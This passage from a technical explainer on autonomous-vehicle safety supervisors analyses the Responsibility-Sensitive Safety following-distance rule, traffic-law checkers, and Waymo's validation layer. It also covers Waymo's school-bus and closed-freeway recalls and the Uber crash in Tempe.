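In this design, a learned quantity can also bypass the supervisor. The filter corrects the curvature but not the friction estimate, which goes straight into the equations the conventional controller uses to hold the drift. Zhou and colleagues restrict that estimate to a fixed range, but an overconfident value within the range could still make the controller aim for a drift that the tyres cannot sustain, on a path that the filter has approved. Claiming that the car is safe whatever the learner outputs would require proof that every friction value in the range is harmless, just as the guarantee for the assembly-line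 governor covers every load its tray might carry.

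## The following-distance rule proposed for self-driving cars

The cruise governor relied on the car ahead never braking harder than 1.5 m/s², so its protection would fail if that car made an emergency stop. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules whose following distance allows for emergency stops. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it as an industry-wide standard in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). All three worked at Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems to carmakers.

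"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" aims for rules that engineers can prove safe. It estimates that it would take about 30 billion miles of test driving to show that a car was a thousand times less likely than a human driver to cause a death.

RSS does not depend on how a car chooses its actions, so it can supervise a learned controller. Under its rules, a car must not run into the one in front or cut in recklessly. It must give way even to drivers who wrongly take its right of way, and take care where its view is blocked. It must also avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. The rule about the car in front has the simplest mathematics, and the other rules use the same method.

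### Deriving the minimum gap

Suppose a rear car at speed v_r follows a front car at speed v_f, and the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. Four assumptions determine how large the gap must be:

- ρ, the time the rear car takes to respond
- a, the most it might accelerate during that time
- b_r, the braking it is then sure to achieve
- b_f, the hardest the front car will brake

The front car travels v_f² / 2b_f before it stops. The rear car travels v_r ρ + ½aρ² before it responds, by which time its speed is v_r + aρ, and then needs (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_r to stop. The minimum gap is the difference between the two cars' totals:

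d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f

If the result is negative, d is zero. In the worst case the cars stop bumper to bumper, so no shorter gap would do.

Comparing only the stopping points works because b_r is smaller than b_f in RSS. The front car brakes harder, so once the two cars are at the same speed, the gap shrinks until both have stopped. If the rear car brakes harder, the cars may be closest while both are still moving. For example, ignoring response time, a car travelling at 30 m/s that brakes at 9 m/s² needs a gap of 18.75 metres behind a car travelling at 15 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s², although their stopping distances differ by only 12.5 metres. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous scenarios for testing self-driving software, handles this case by requiring the smallest gap during braking to stay above zero.

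Now take two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², rear braking of 4 and front braking of 8. The formula gives

d = 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.1 ≈ 58 metres

If the rear car's assumed braking is 6 m/s² instead of 4, the third term falls to 56.3 and the gap to about 30 metres. Changing this one parameter halves the distance, and the proof is equally valid for both values. But if engineers assume 6 and the brakes deliver only 4, in the worst case the rear car hits the stationary car in front at about 15 m/s.

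The limit assumed for the front car's braking, b_f, involves a similar choice. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a higher b_f covers more real situations but makes the following car drive more defensively. With no limit, the following car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were already stationary, which requires a gap of 97 metres in this example. The researchers wanted regulators to set the values, since a following driver cannot know how hard the car in front can brake.

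### The proper response, and why it works

When the gap falls below d, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response. During the response time it may do anything except accelerate harder than a. It must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A stationary car with an unsafe gap must not set off. The parameter b_r therefore determines how hard the car must brake in these situations as well as what its brakes must be capable of, so an engineer who raises it to shorten the required gap also makes the car's stops harsher.

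The proof that the rule prevents collisions uses induction from one safe moment to the next. A car sets off only when its gap is safe. If the gap stays safe forever, the cars never touch, because they would have to pass through an unsafe gap first. Otherwise, the gap at some moment shrinks to exactly d. The formula makes d large enough that the proper response, starting from that gap, prevents a collision under the hardest assumed braking until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. A stopped car waits for a safe gap, so in either case the car reaches another safe moment without a collision, and the same argument applies again.

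The car may spend several seconds below d while it brakes, just as a machine under the generalized governor may leave its returnable set for a while. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved the lengthwise rule safe and optimal using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

The minimum sideways gap is calculated in a similar way. The formula allows for the possibility that each car might drift towards the other for the response time and then correct, and it adds a small margin. A situation is dangerous only if the lengthwise and sideways gaps are both too small, since cars in neighbouring lanes often have no lengthwise gap. The required response depends on which gap became unsafe last. A car that drifts over from the next lane must stop moving sideways, while a car that catches up with another in its own lane must brake.

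### Being blameless and not crashing

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that responds properly will not hit the car ahead, provided the car ahead brakes no harder than b_f and does not reverse. They also prove that there are no collisions if all road users follow all the rules, a result they call "utopia".

Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash if it failed to make the proper response. This is a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable precautions against harming others. A car that follows the rules can still crash. For example, a car in the middle lane of a busy highway, with vehicles on every side, can do nothing if one of them swerves into it.

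Under RSS, a self-driving car can crash without being responsible, as an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues shows. The car follows a van at a proper distance. The van swerves at the last moment around a stationary car, and the self-driving car, hemmed in by traffic beside it, hits the stationary car. Under RSS, the follower may assume that the van is keeping a safe distance from anything ahead, so the follower is not responsible. The van broke the rules but hit nothing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that such a crash has no clear culprit. To prevent it, the follower would have to keep its full stopping distance from the van, which is 45 metres at 30 m/s with braking of 10 m/s². They reject this requirement because ordinary drivers follow much more closely.

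When the paper appeared, EE Times reported that critics asked whether safety was the same as assigning fault, and how an industry could define safety for its own product. Mobileye's *Paving the way toward safer roads for all* replied that RSS was far from "a system designed to avoid liability" and was meant to hold cars to the highest safety standards. The critics had a point, because a fleet could be blameless in every crash and still crash more often than human drivers. Mobileye's later paper, *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024), addresses this by requiring a failure rate no higher than that of human drivers, as well as the elimination of unreasonable risk. It also calls for each company to disclose where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk.

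### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

In 2022 the IEEE, an engineering association, issued standard 2846 on what a self-driving car may assume about other road users. Jack Weast, who had presented RSS for Mobileye, chaired the working group until that year, when Francesca Favaro of Waymo became acting chair. An overview by IEEE (2022) defines reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

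The standard covers common situations, such as following another vehicle, driving alongside one and approaching a junction with a blocked view, and lists the quantities that a developer must put a limit on in each. For following, the only quantity is how hard the vehicle ahead will brake.

The standard leaves developers to choose the values they assume. It suggests methods for checking those values but sets no pass mark. According to the overview, only two regulations specified such values at the time. Germany let developers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a United Nations rule on automated lane keeping treated braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. In the example at 25 m/s, assuming 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² adds about 8 metres to the gap. A companion document, 3321-2024, gives guidance on finding and validating values.

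Some drivers will occasionally exceed a limit based on a credible rate of occurrence. The proof still covers the worst case, but that case is now defined by a judgement about frequency, so in practice the protection is statistical. The IEEE standard also does not cover errors of perception or prediction, and IEEE states that compliance does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

### Sensors, wet roads and pedestrians

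*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) objects that the rule has no gap to check if the perception software misses the car ahead. To guard against such misses, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that a car have at least two independent sensing systems, each able to detect any object without the other. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) develops the argument for a target of one dangerous sensing failure in 10 million hours. Nobody can test for that rate directly, but if two systems each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours.

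The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the two systems fail independently. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects both, such as heavy spray, they fail together about once in a million hours, ten times as often as the target allows. Many errors are harmless, though, because a missed vehicle matters only when the car needed to react to it. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which has Mobileye co-authors, used traffic data from German highways to estimate how much this helps, and still found that limiting collisions to one per million hours requires a perception error rate below 10⁻⁵.

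Rain and snow reduce how hard a car can reliably brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say the rule's parameters can change with the road surface, and *VLM-CASE* (2026) proposes setting the car's assumed braking to the friction coefficient times gravity, up to the limit of the brakes, and adding distance when visibility is poor. In the example at 25 m/s, with the front car still braking at 8 m/s², a fall in friction from 0.8 to 0.4 raises the minimum gap from 17 metres to 60, before any allowance for visibility. A gap of 19 metres would be enough if the front car had lost the same grip, but it would be unsafe if the front car had better tyres or was on a dry patch. The car must also estimate the friction before it brakes. If it uses a learned model to do so, the guarantee depends on that model's estimate, as it did for the drifting car in the previous section.

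RSS uses different numbers for pedestrians and also considers who has priority. On a residential street, where pedestrians have priority, a person standing in the road might accelerate at 2 m/s² during a half-second response time and cover 50 centimetres before stopping, so a car must be able to stop outside that radius. At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the car may assume that anyone on the pavement will stay there, and it need not slow down. Under RSS, the car is not responsible if someone, such as a young child, steps out when it is too close to stop.

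A pedestrian's assumed speed is no easier to choose than a car's assumed braking. The IEEE overview lists published values from an average of 1.5 m/s to a maximum of 12.4 m/s, which is about the top speed of the fastest sprinter on record. A car that planned for the maximum could hardly move through a town, but the average does not account for people who run. The proponents' best reply is that limits can vary by place. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* gives the example of a school drop-off zone, where drivers expect children to appear from behind vehicles.

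### Dense traffic and conflicting rules

At 25 m/s, a lane can carry about 1,400 cars an hour if each is 5 metres long and leaves a gap of 58 metres, or about 2,600 if the gap is 30 metres. A busy motorway lane carries roughly 2,000. In such traffic, other drivers would be tempted to move into a 58-metre gap, and a self-driving car would have to brake each time to restore it. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026), which uses the RSS distance formula to separate aircraft, notes that the formula's effect on traffic flow "is not guaranteed".

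Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that a computer responds faster than a person and brakes more effectively, so regulators could allow self-driving cars a shorter response time and a higher b_r. The higher b_r also fits their own view of what is practical. They dismissed a gap of 45 metres at 30 m/s, or 1.5 seconds, as more than drivers leave. By that standard, the 58-metre gap is too long at 2.3 seconds, but the 30-metre gap is acceptable at 1.2 seconds. The rule therefore seems compatible with ordinary traffic only when the car can count on strong braking, which it cannot do on a wet road.

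Rules that apply to every neighbour at once could also contradict each other. RSS avoids most conflicts by never obliging a car to speed up. If cars had to accelerate away from tailgaters, a car with traffic in front and behind might have to brake and accelerate at the same time. Under RSS, the car works out the most it may accelerate with respect to each neighbour and obeys the lowest limit.

RSS is harder to apply at junctions, because staying in lane with respect to one road can mean leaving the lane of another. RSS gives one route priority there, and a car on the other route must brake if it cannot otherwise stay clear. An emergency swerve must respect the limits for all other road users, so a car may have to hit the obstacle in front if the next lane is occupied. According to Mobileye, a car may cross a lane marking or use the shoulder to avoid a crash, so RSS takes precedence over written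 traffic law.

### In Mobileye's cars and in outside tests

Mobileye still builds on the rule. *MaaS and robotaxis at scale* (Mobileye, 2026) names RSS as one of two safety frameworks in Mobileye Drive, the company's system for driverless vehicles. In the other, an independent layer called the Guardian monitors and validates each driving decision. The document does not give the braking limits the cars use, so an outsider cannot tell whether they follow at about 58 metres or 30. According to Mobileye (2026), by September 2026 more than 60% of Germany's valid permits for Level 4 testing (driving without human supervision under defined conditions) were for vehicles with Mobileye Drive.

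In March 2026 the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system for self-driving vehicles. According to Mobileye, the year-long audit checked its processes, policies and division of responsibilities against a European regulation. The audit is useful evidence about the organization, but it did not test the following-distance rule.

Outside researchers have tested the rule in their own implementations. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compared several supervisors on scenarios in which the main driving software had a fault. The RSS supervisor could not keep the car going in either of the two scenarios where an object stayed in front, and its interventions required braking at 8 m/s². The paper's own design needed to brake that hard in only one scenario, at speeds above 10 m/s. The comparison deserves some caution because the inventors of a competing design ran it, but one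 would expect this result from the formula, since a supervisor that can only enlarge a gap will stop behind an obstacle that a driver would steer around.

### Enforcing written traffic law

A car can keep every distance that RSS requires and still run a red light on an empty road. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes a supervisor that enforces written traffic law. The researchers attached it to two versions of Apollo, an open-source self-driving system, and gave it a version of China's traffic regulations written in signal temporal logic, a formal language that can express requirements such as "always" and "within three seconds".

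Sun and colleagues' translation of the red-light rule requires a car's speed to fall below 0.5 m/s within three seconds if the light is red, the car is within 2 metres of the stop line, and it is not turning right. The regulation contains none of these numbers. They are adjustable constants that make the rule precise enough to check, so a traffic-law supervisor also depends on chosen parameters.

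REDriver intercepts Apollo's planned path, combines it with Apollo's predictions for other road users and traffic lights, and calculates how close the plan comes to breaking each rule. In one example, the plan puts the car 0.75 metres past the stop line at 3.89 m/s when the light is due to turn red. When a violation looks likely, REDriver adjusts the planned quantity that should give the largest improvement for the smallest change. A second check covers commands outside the path, such as switching on fog lights.

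REDriver significantly reduced violations in tests on scenarios designed to provoke them, and it added little computing time. But it provides weaker assurance than RSS because it checks the plan against one predicted future, not against the worst that others might do. A pedestrian who moves unexpectedly can invalidate the check. Sun and colleagues try to compensate by having REDriver act before a violation is imminent. They assume accurate sensor data, as the RSS proof does.

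Commercial systems have since added checks of the planned path before the car follows it. Examples are Mobileye's Guardian and Waymo's validation layer, which is covered in the next section.

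## Waymo's onboard validation layer and the closed-freeway recalls

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in cities across the United States. A learned model in each car proposes a path, and a supervisor that Waymo calls the validation layer checks it before the car follows it. This design resembles Mobileye's, but outsiders can learn more about how Waymo's cars fail. Several failures led to recalls, and American rules require manufacturers to explain each recall in writing. Between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses and drove into closed freeway lanes.

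### What Waymo has disclosed

Two company blog posts describe the layer. The first, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025), describes a large neural network, the Waymo Foundation Model, that takes in sensor data through two channels. The faster channel merges camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data into a list of objects and their properties, along with embeddings, which are strings of numbers that other parts of the network can use. The slower channel, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on a road whose lanes are otherwise clear, and this channel can prompt the car to turn around.

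Both channels feed a component called the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, generates trajectories for the car, and produces "signals for trajectory validation". The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller models with a similar structure to imitate it. The validation layer checks the trajectories the onboard model generates.

The second post, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), describes the layer as an independent "hard backstop" that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. But in the same passage, Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and mentions techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

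Waymo describes only the monitor in any detail, out of the three parts of a supervisor. In neither post does it explain what the car does after the layer rejects a trajectory, which could be anything from taking the next-best one to braking hard. It also gives no numerical limits and does not say how often the layer intervenes.

Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, defended the design in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. Competitors such as Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems, in which neural networks turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Thirumalai said Waymo had found that pure end-to-end systems could not meet its safety bar at its scale of operation. Axios points out that Waymo has a commercial interest here, since strict standards favour the company with the most driverless experience.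 The technical point is still a good one, because an end-to-end network need not produce a list of objects or lanes, and without one a separate checker has little to measure a trajectory against.

### How independent the checker is

A separate program that can veto a trajectory is independent of the driving model only in a weak sense. It can catch some of the model's mistakes, such as a turn too sharp for the car's speed. But the case for a supervisor is that engineers can concentrate on verifying it, which works only if the supervisor stays right when the model is wrong. It can't do so reliably if both get their information about the road from the same source.

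Waymo's December post suggests that the driving model and the validation layer share perception, at least in part. The component that generates the trajectories also generates the validation signals, from the same processed sensor data. Waymo may have given the layer some separate perception that the post doesn't describe. But if a shared network fails to detect a row of cones, the driving model may propose a path between them, and the layer may approve it.

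Suppose the driving model proposes entering a closed lane at 1 in 100 closures, and the layer misses 1 in 100 of those proposals. If these errors are unrelated, the car enters a closed lane at 1 closure in 10,000. Now suppose that half of the bad proposals happen because the perception shared by the model and the layer missed the closure, so the layer misses all of them too. The car then enters a closed lane at about 1 closure in 200, because the layer removes only about half of the errors rather than 99%.

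The damage done by shared perception depends on which limit the layer is checking. To check that a bend is not too sharp, the layer needs little more than the car's speed, the curvature and the grip of the road. To check for collisions, it also needs the positions of nearby objects. To check traffic law, it needs an interpretation of those objects, such as whether a row of cones closes the lane or only marks its edge, or whether a bus has its stop arm out. These interpretations depend most on learned perception, and most of Waymo's recalls concern them.

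Sharing perception also has advantages. The combined camera, lidar and radar data presumably give the car its best view of its surroundings, and a checker with poorer perception of its own would reject good paths and miss hazards that the driving model had detected. Waymo could not easily avoid learned components in the layer either, because nobody has written a formula that recognises a closed lane in sensor data. However, a "hard" limit applied to a learned estimate is only as dependable as the estimate.

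### Nvidia's two stacks

The chip company NVIDIA has taken a different approach with DRIVE AV, its driving software for carmakers. DRIVE AV pairs two stacks, each of which turns sensor data into driving decisions. One is an end-to-end stack built around Alpamayo, a model that combines vision, language and action. The other is a safety-certified stack with its own planning and what NVIDIA calls "classical" perception. The software debuted in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as a "Level 2++" system, which means a human driver must still supervise it. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* likewise describes Alpamayo as paired with "independent safety checks".

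A stack with its own perception is more independent than one that is only a separate program. The other stack may detect a cone that Alpamayo misses. But the two could fail together if they depend on the same sensors or if a closure is unusual enough that neither recognises it. Certification is evidence of careful engineering, but it does not show that a stack will recognise every closure.

Nvidia does not explain on either page how the car chooses between the stacks when they disagree. If the car brakes whenever either stack detects an obstacle, it also brakes for the false alarms of both. If each stack has one false alarm per 1,000 miles, the car brakes needlessly about twice in that distance. If one stack can overrule the other, the car may again fail to brake for an obstacle that the overruling stack misses. In the CLA, the human driver can decide what to do, but a driverless taxi needs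 a rule for resolving the disagreement.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on too early. That December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It owns all of them and had already updated them, so the recall amounted to a public explanation, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States. The report gives Waymo's own account, because manufacturers supply the contents of these reports.

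The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to get out of the way.

| Option | Is the car blocking a priority vehicle? | Does it pass a bus with its stop arm out? |
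|---|---|---|
| Stay stopped | Yes, by the software's estimate | No |
| Drive on | No | Yes |

The car moved only because the software made two errors at once. Staying stopped would have satisfied both rules if the software had correctly estimated that the car was not in the way, and ranking the stop arm first would have kept the car stopped despite the bad estimate. The faulty ranking could therefore remain in the software without causing trouble until Waymo changed a different part.

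One of the main attractions of a supervisor is that engineers need not verify it again each time they change the controller. They can skip that work only if the supervisor does not depend on the part they changed and has its own limits in the right order.

Waymo found the cause in October and updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and it pointed out that the sensors for detecting people kept working as the cars passed the buses. But the law requires drivers to stop even when they see no child, because one may come out from behind the bus, where neither a driver nor a sensor can see.

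The update did not end the problem. On 12 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus that was picking up students. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there were no crashes.

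In that case the car stayed within the limit until a person gave it false information. A checker that treats a remote assistant's answer as true will approve whatever follows from it. The checker could be designed to hold the car still whenever the car's own sensors indicate an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant says, but the car presumably asked because its software was unsure. The Board's account is preliminary, and investigators have not yet determined a probable cause.

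On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 update had fixed the defect. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents took place after Waymo said it had finished the update. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin counted 19 violations and schools in Atlanta counted six. Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. If so, later changes may have worked where the recall update did not, although citations include only the violations that someone recorded and pursued.

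### Flooded lanes and closed freeways

A car can also detect a hazard and respond too weakly. In May 2026 Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) because its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane on a faster road. Until it had a permanent fix, Waymo tightened the weather restrictions on its service and updated the cars' maps, according to NHTSA.

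The freeway failures began at about the same time. Waymo describes them in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles. On 11 April one car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. The cars had not recognised the signs for these planned closures. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures.

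On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a freeway closure and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It said the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Fixing the first fault requires changing how the cars rank hazards, while fixing the second requires better perception.

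The June remedy addressed both faults. Waymo improved how its cars recognize construction zones, gave these zones higher priority relative to other freeway hazards, and made cars slow down when they detect that they might be in one. It also took steps to keep cars away from planned closures, and it let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the new software.

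Waymo cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. In early November, three drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates this to 5 November. Another car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it, according to Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

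California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a department spokesperson calls the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and says the cars repeatedly entered active work zones, even after the restrictions and corrections that followed the events of 18 May. The ban stays in place until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Waymo told Paoletto (2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*) that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company then took its cars off freeways in every market, its second such halt of the year.

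On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. Each apparently covers its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers. One concerns closed freeway lanes and lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo had no permanent remedy by the end of November, so the cars are staying off freeways for now.

The other recall followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car obeyed the officer at first, but then something temporarily blocked its view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A signal to stay stopped still applies when a passing truck hides the officer, so a car that responds only to what it can currently see will stop enforcing that limit too soon. Waymo completed an update on 6 November.

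### Unseen and outranked limits

Waymo's filings on school buses and construction zones describe the automated driving system as a whole and do not mention the validation layer, so an outsider cannot tell what the layer did in these cases or how many other incursions it prevented. It may have had no rule against entering a closed lane. It may have had such a rule but approved the trajectory because shared perception had missed the closure or because another limit ranked higher. Or it may have rejected the first trajectory, and the car then followed a substitute that was no better.

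The incidents show that the complete system, including the supervisor, did not enforce these limits. The stated causes suggest why a checker would have difficulty enforcing them.

The supervisor can check a path only against its estimate of the road. If the car has not recognised a closure and the estimate shows the closed lane as open, a path down that lane passes the check, however rigorously the engineers verified the checking software.

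Late recognition can be nearly as bad. A car travelling at 29 m/s (about 65 mph) that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 70 metres to stop. If it recognises a closure only 40 metres before the first cone and has no open lane to move into, it is outside the safe set. The June remedy slows a car that may already be in a construction zone, which should make a collision there less likely and less severe, but it does not help a car that recognises the zone too late to stay out.

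Cones and parked work vehicles are common beside freeways, so a layer that rejected every path leading near a possible closure would make the car stop often, which would be dangerous in fast traffic. Someone therefore has to choose how confident the car must be before it treats a lane as closed, and even a perfectly enforced limit depends on that threshold.

When no available path satisfies every limit, the order of priority determines which limit the car breaks. Most people would rank avoiding a collision above staying out of a closed lane, and in a real emergency they would be right. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety similarly lets a car cross a lane marking to avoid a crash. But a strict ranking works badly when the higher-ranked hazard is uncertain or minor, because it puts avoiding a 1% chance of hitting some debris above avoiding near-certain entry into a lane where people are working.

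The alternative is to weigh each hazard by how likely and how serious it is. That would handle the debris sensibly, but closed lanes would no longer be a hard limit, since a large enough risk elsewhere could outweigh it. Waymo's filing does not specify which method its software uses. The June remedy "more appropriately" prioritises construction zones, which is consistent with either a new priority order or new weights.

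The surest remedy has been to keep the cars away from the situation, since a car that never uses a freeway does not have to recognise a closed freeway lane. Waymo used such restrictions for floods and for freeways, and the November ban imposes the same measure from outside. These restrictions apply before the journey begins, when the planner needs only the route or the weather, but passengers lose the freeway service. Checking routes against published roadworks disrupts the service less, but it misses unannounced closures and patrol cars that have just begun to hold back traffic.

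### What the crash statistics measure

Despite these failures, Waymo has a strong crash record. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. In its December 2025 post, Waymo had claimed a larger reduction, of more than tenfold, in serious-injury crashes.

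Waymo's published studies compare its taxis with human drivers by crashes per mile. For the taxis, researchers divide the crashes Waymo reports by the miles its cars drive without a human driver. For people, they use police records and mileage estimates from the places where Waymo operates. They correct for crashes not reported to the police and give more weight to the areas where the taxis drive most. Drivers in dense cities have more crashes per mile than drivers on country roads, so comparing the taxis with the national average would be misleading.

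If human drivers have, say, four injury crashes per million miles in those places, they would have 1,080 over 270 million miles. An 82% reduction would leave the taxis with about 194. With counts this large, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The human rate is partly an estimate, because it is corrected for unreported crashes, but even if it were 50% too high, the true reduction would still be 73%. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so only about three would be expected over this distance, too few to compare fatal crash rates precisely.

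The figure reflects the combined effect of the sensors, the driving model, the validation layer, the remote staff, the maps, and Waymo's decisions about where and when to operate, so it cannot isolate the contribution of any one of them. Suppose a driving model proposes a dangerous trajectory once in 100,000 miles and a supervisor blocks 90% of these. The car then follows a dangerous trajectory once in a million miles. A model that proposes one only once in a million miles, paired with a supervisor that blocks nothing, gives the same result. The crash record is therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the roads they have used, but much weaker evidence that the validation layer is the reason.

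A crash rate also doesn't count broken limits that hurt no one. Neither the 11 closed-lane incidents in the November recall nor the car that passed the bus in Austin involved a collision, so none of them add to the number of injury crashes. A Waymo car's collision with a student in Santa Monica in January 2026 does count, because the student reported minor injuries, according to NTSB. An average-cost constraint has the same weakness. Road workers are exposed to a particular risk for a few minutes at a time, so an average over hundreds of millions of ordinary miles is a very poor measure of it.

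California's regulator could therefore be right about the danger in construction zones while Waymo is right about the fleet as a whole. To judge the validation layer, an outsider would need to know how often it rejects a trajectory, how many of those trajectories would have caused harm, and how many harmful ones it lets through. Waymo already tests its driving software in a detailed simulator. It could replay the 11 closed-lane incidents there with the layer on and off, and publish which trajectories the layer rejected.

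## Two crashes that turned on the fallback action

Waymo has not disclosed what its cars do when the validation layer rejects a path, but investigators of two earlier crashes published details of the cars' fallback actions and how they went wrong. In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, after its software recognised an emergency but held back the brakes. In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), ran over a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her underneath it as it tried to pull over.

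### Tempe: a pedestrian with changing labels

The Uber car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own sensors and driving software. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At about 10 p.m. on 18 March, the car was travelling at 44 mph in the right-hand lane as a 49-year-old woman pushed a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk. The table follows the timeline in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

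| Time before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted movement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
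| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and withholds braking |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The software predicted an object's movement from its label and past positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. With each new label, it lost the record of the woman walking towards the car's lane. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the way. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so it could have predicted her path only if it had labelled her a pedestrian and kept that label, which it never did.

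The sensors had located her repeatedly for more than four seconds before the software detected an emergency. A much cruder check that ignored labels and extended the line through her recent positions would probably have shown her heading into the car's lane.

### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression", while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the car gave no alert when the suppression began.

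If the hazard remained after the wait, the software calculated whether braking within those two limits would prevent the collision. If so, the car braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car therefore braked less when it calculated that it could not prevent a collision than when it calculated that it could. By contrast, the car-following supervisor described earlier delays a violation for as long as possible when it cannot prevent one.

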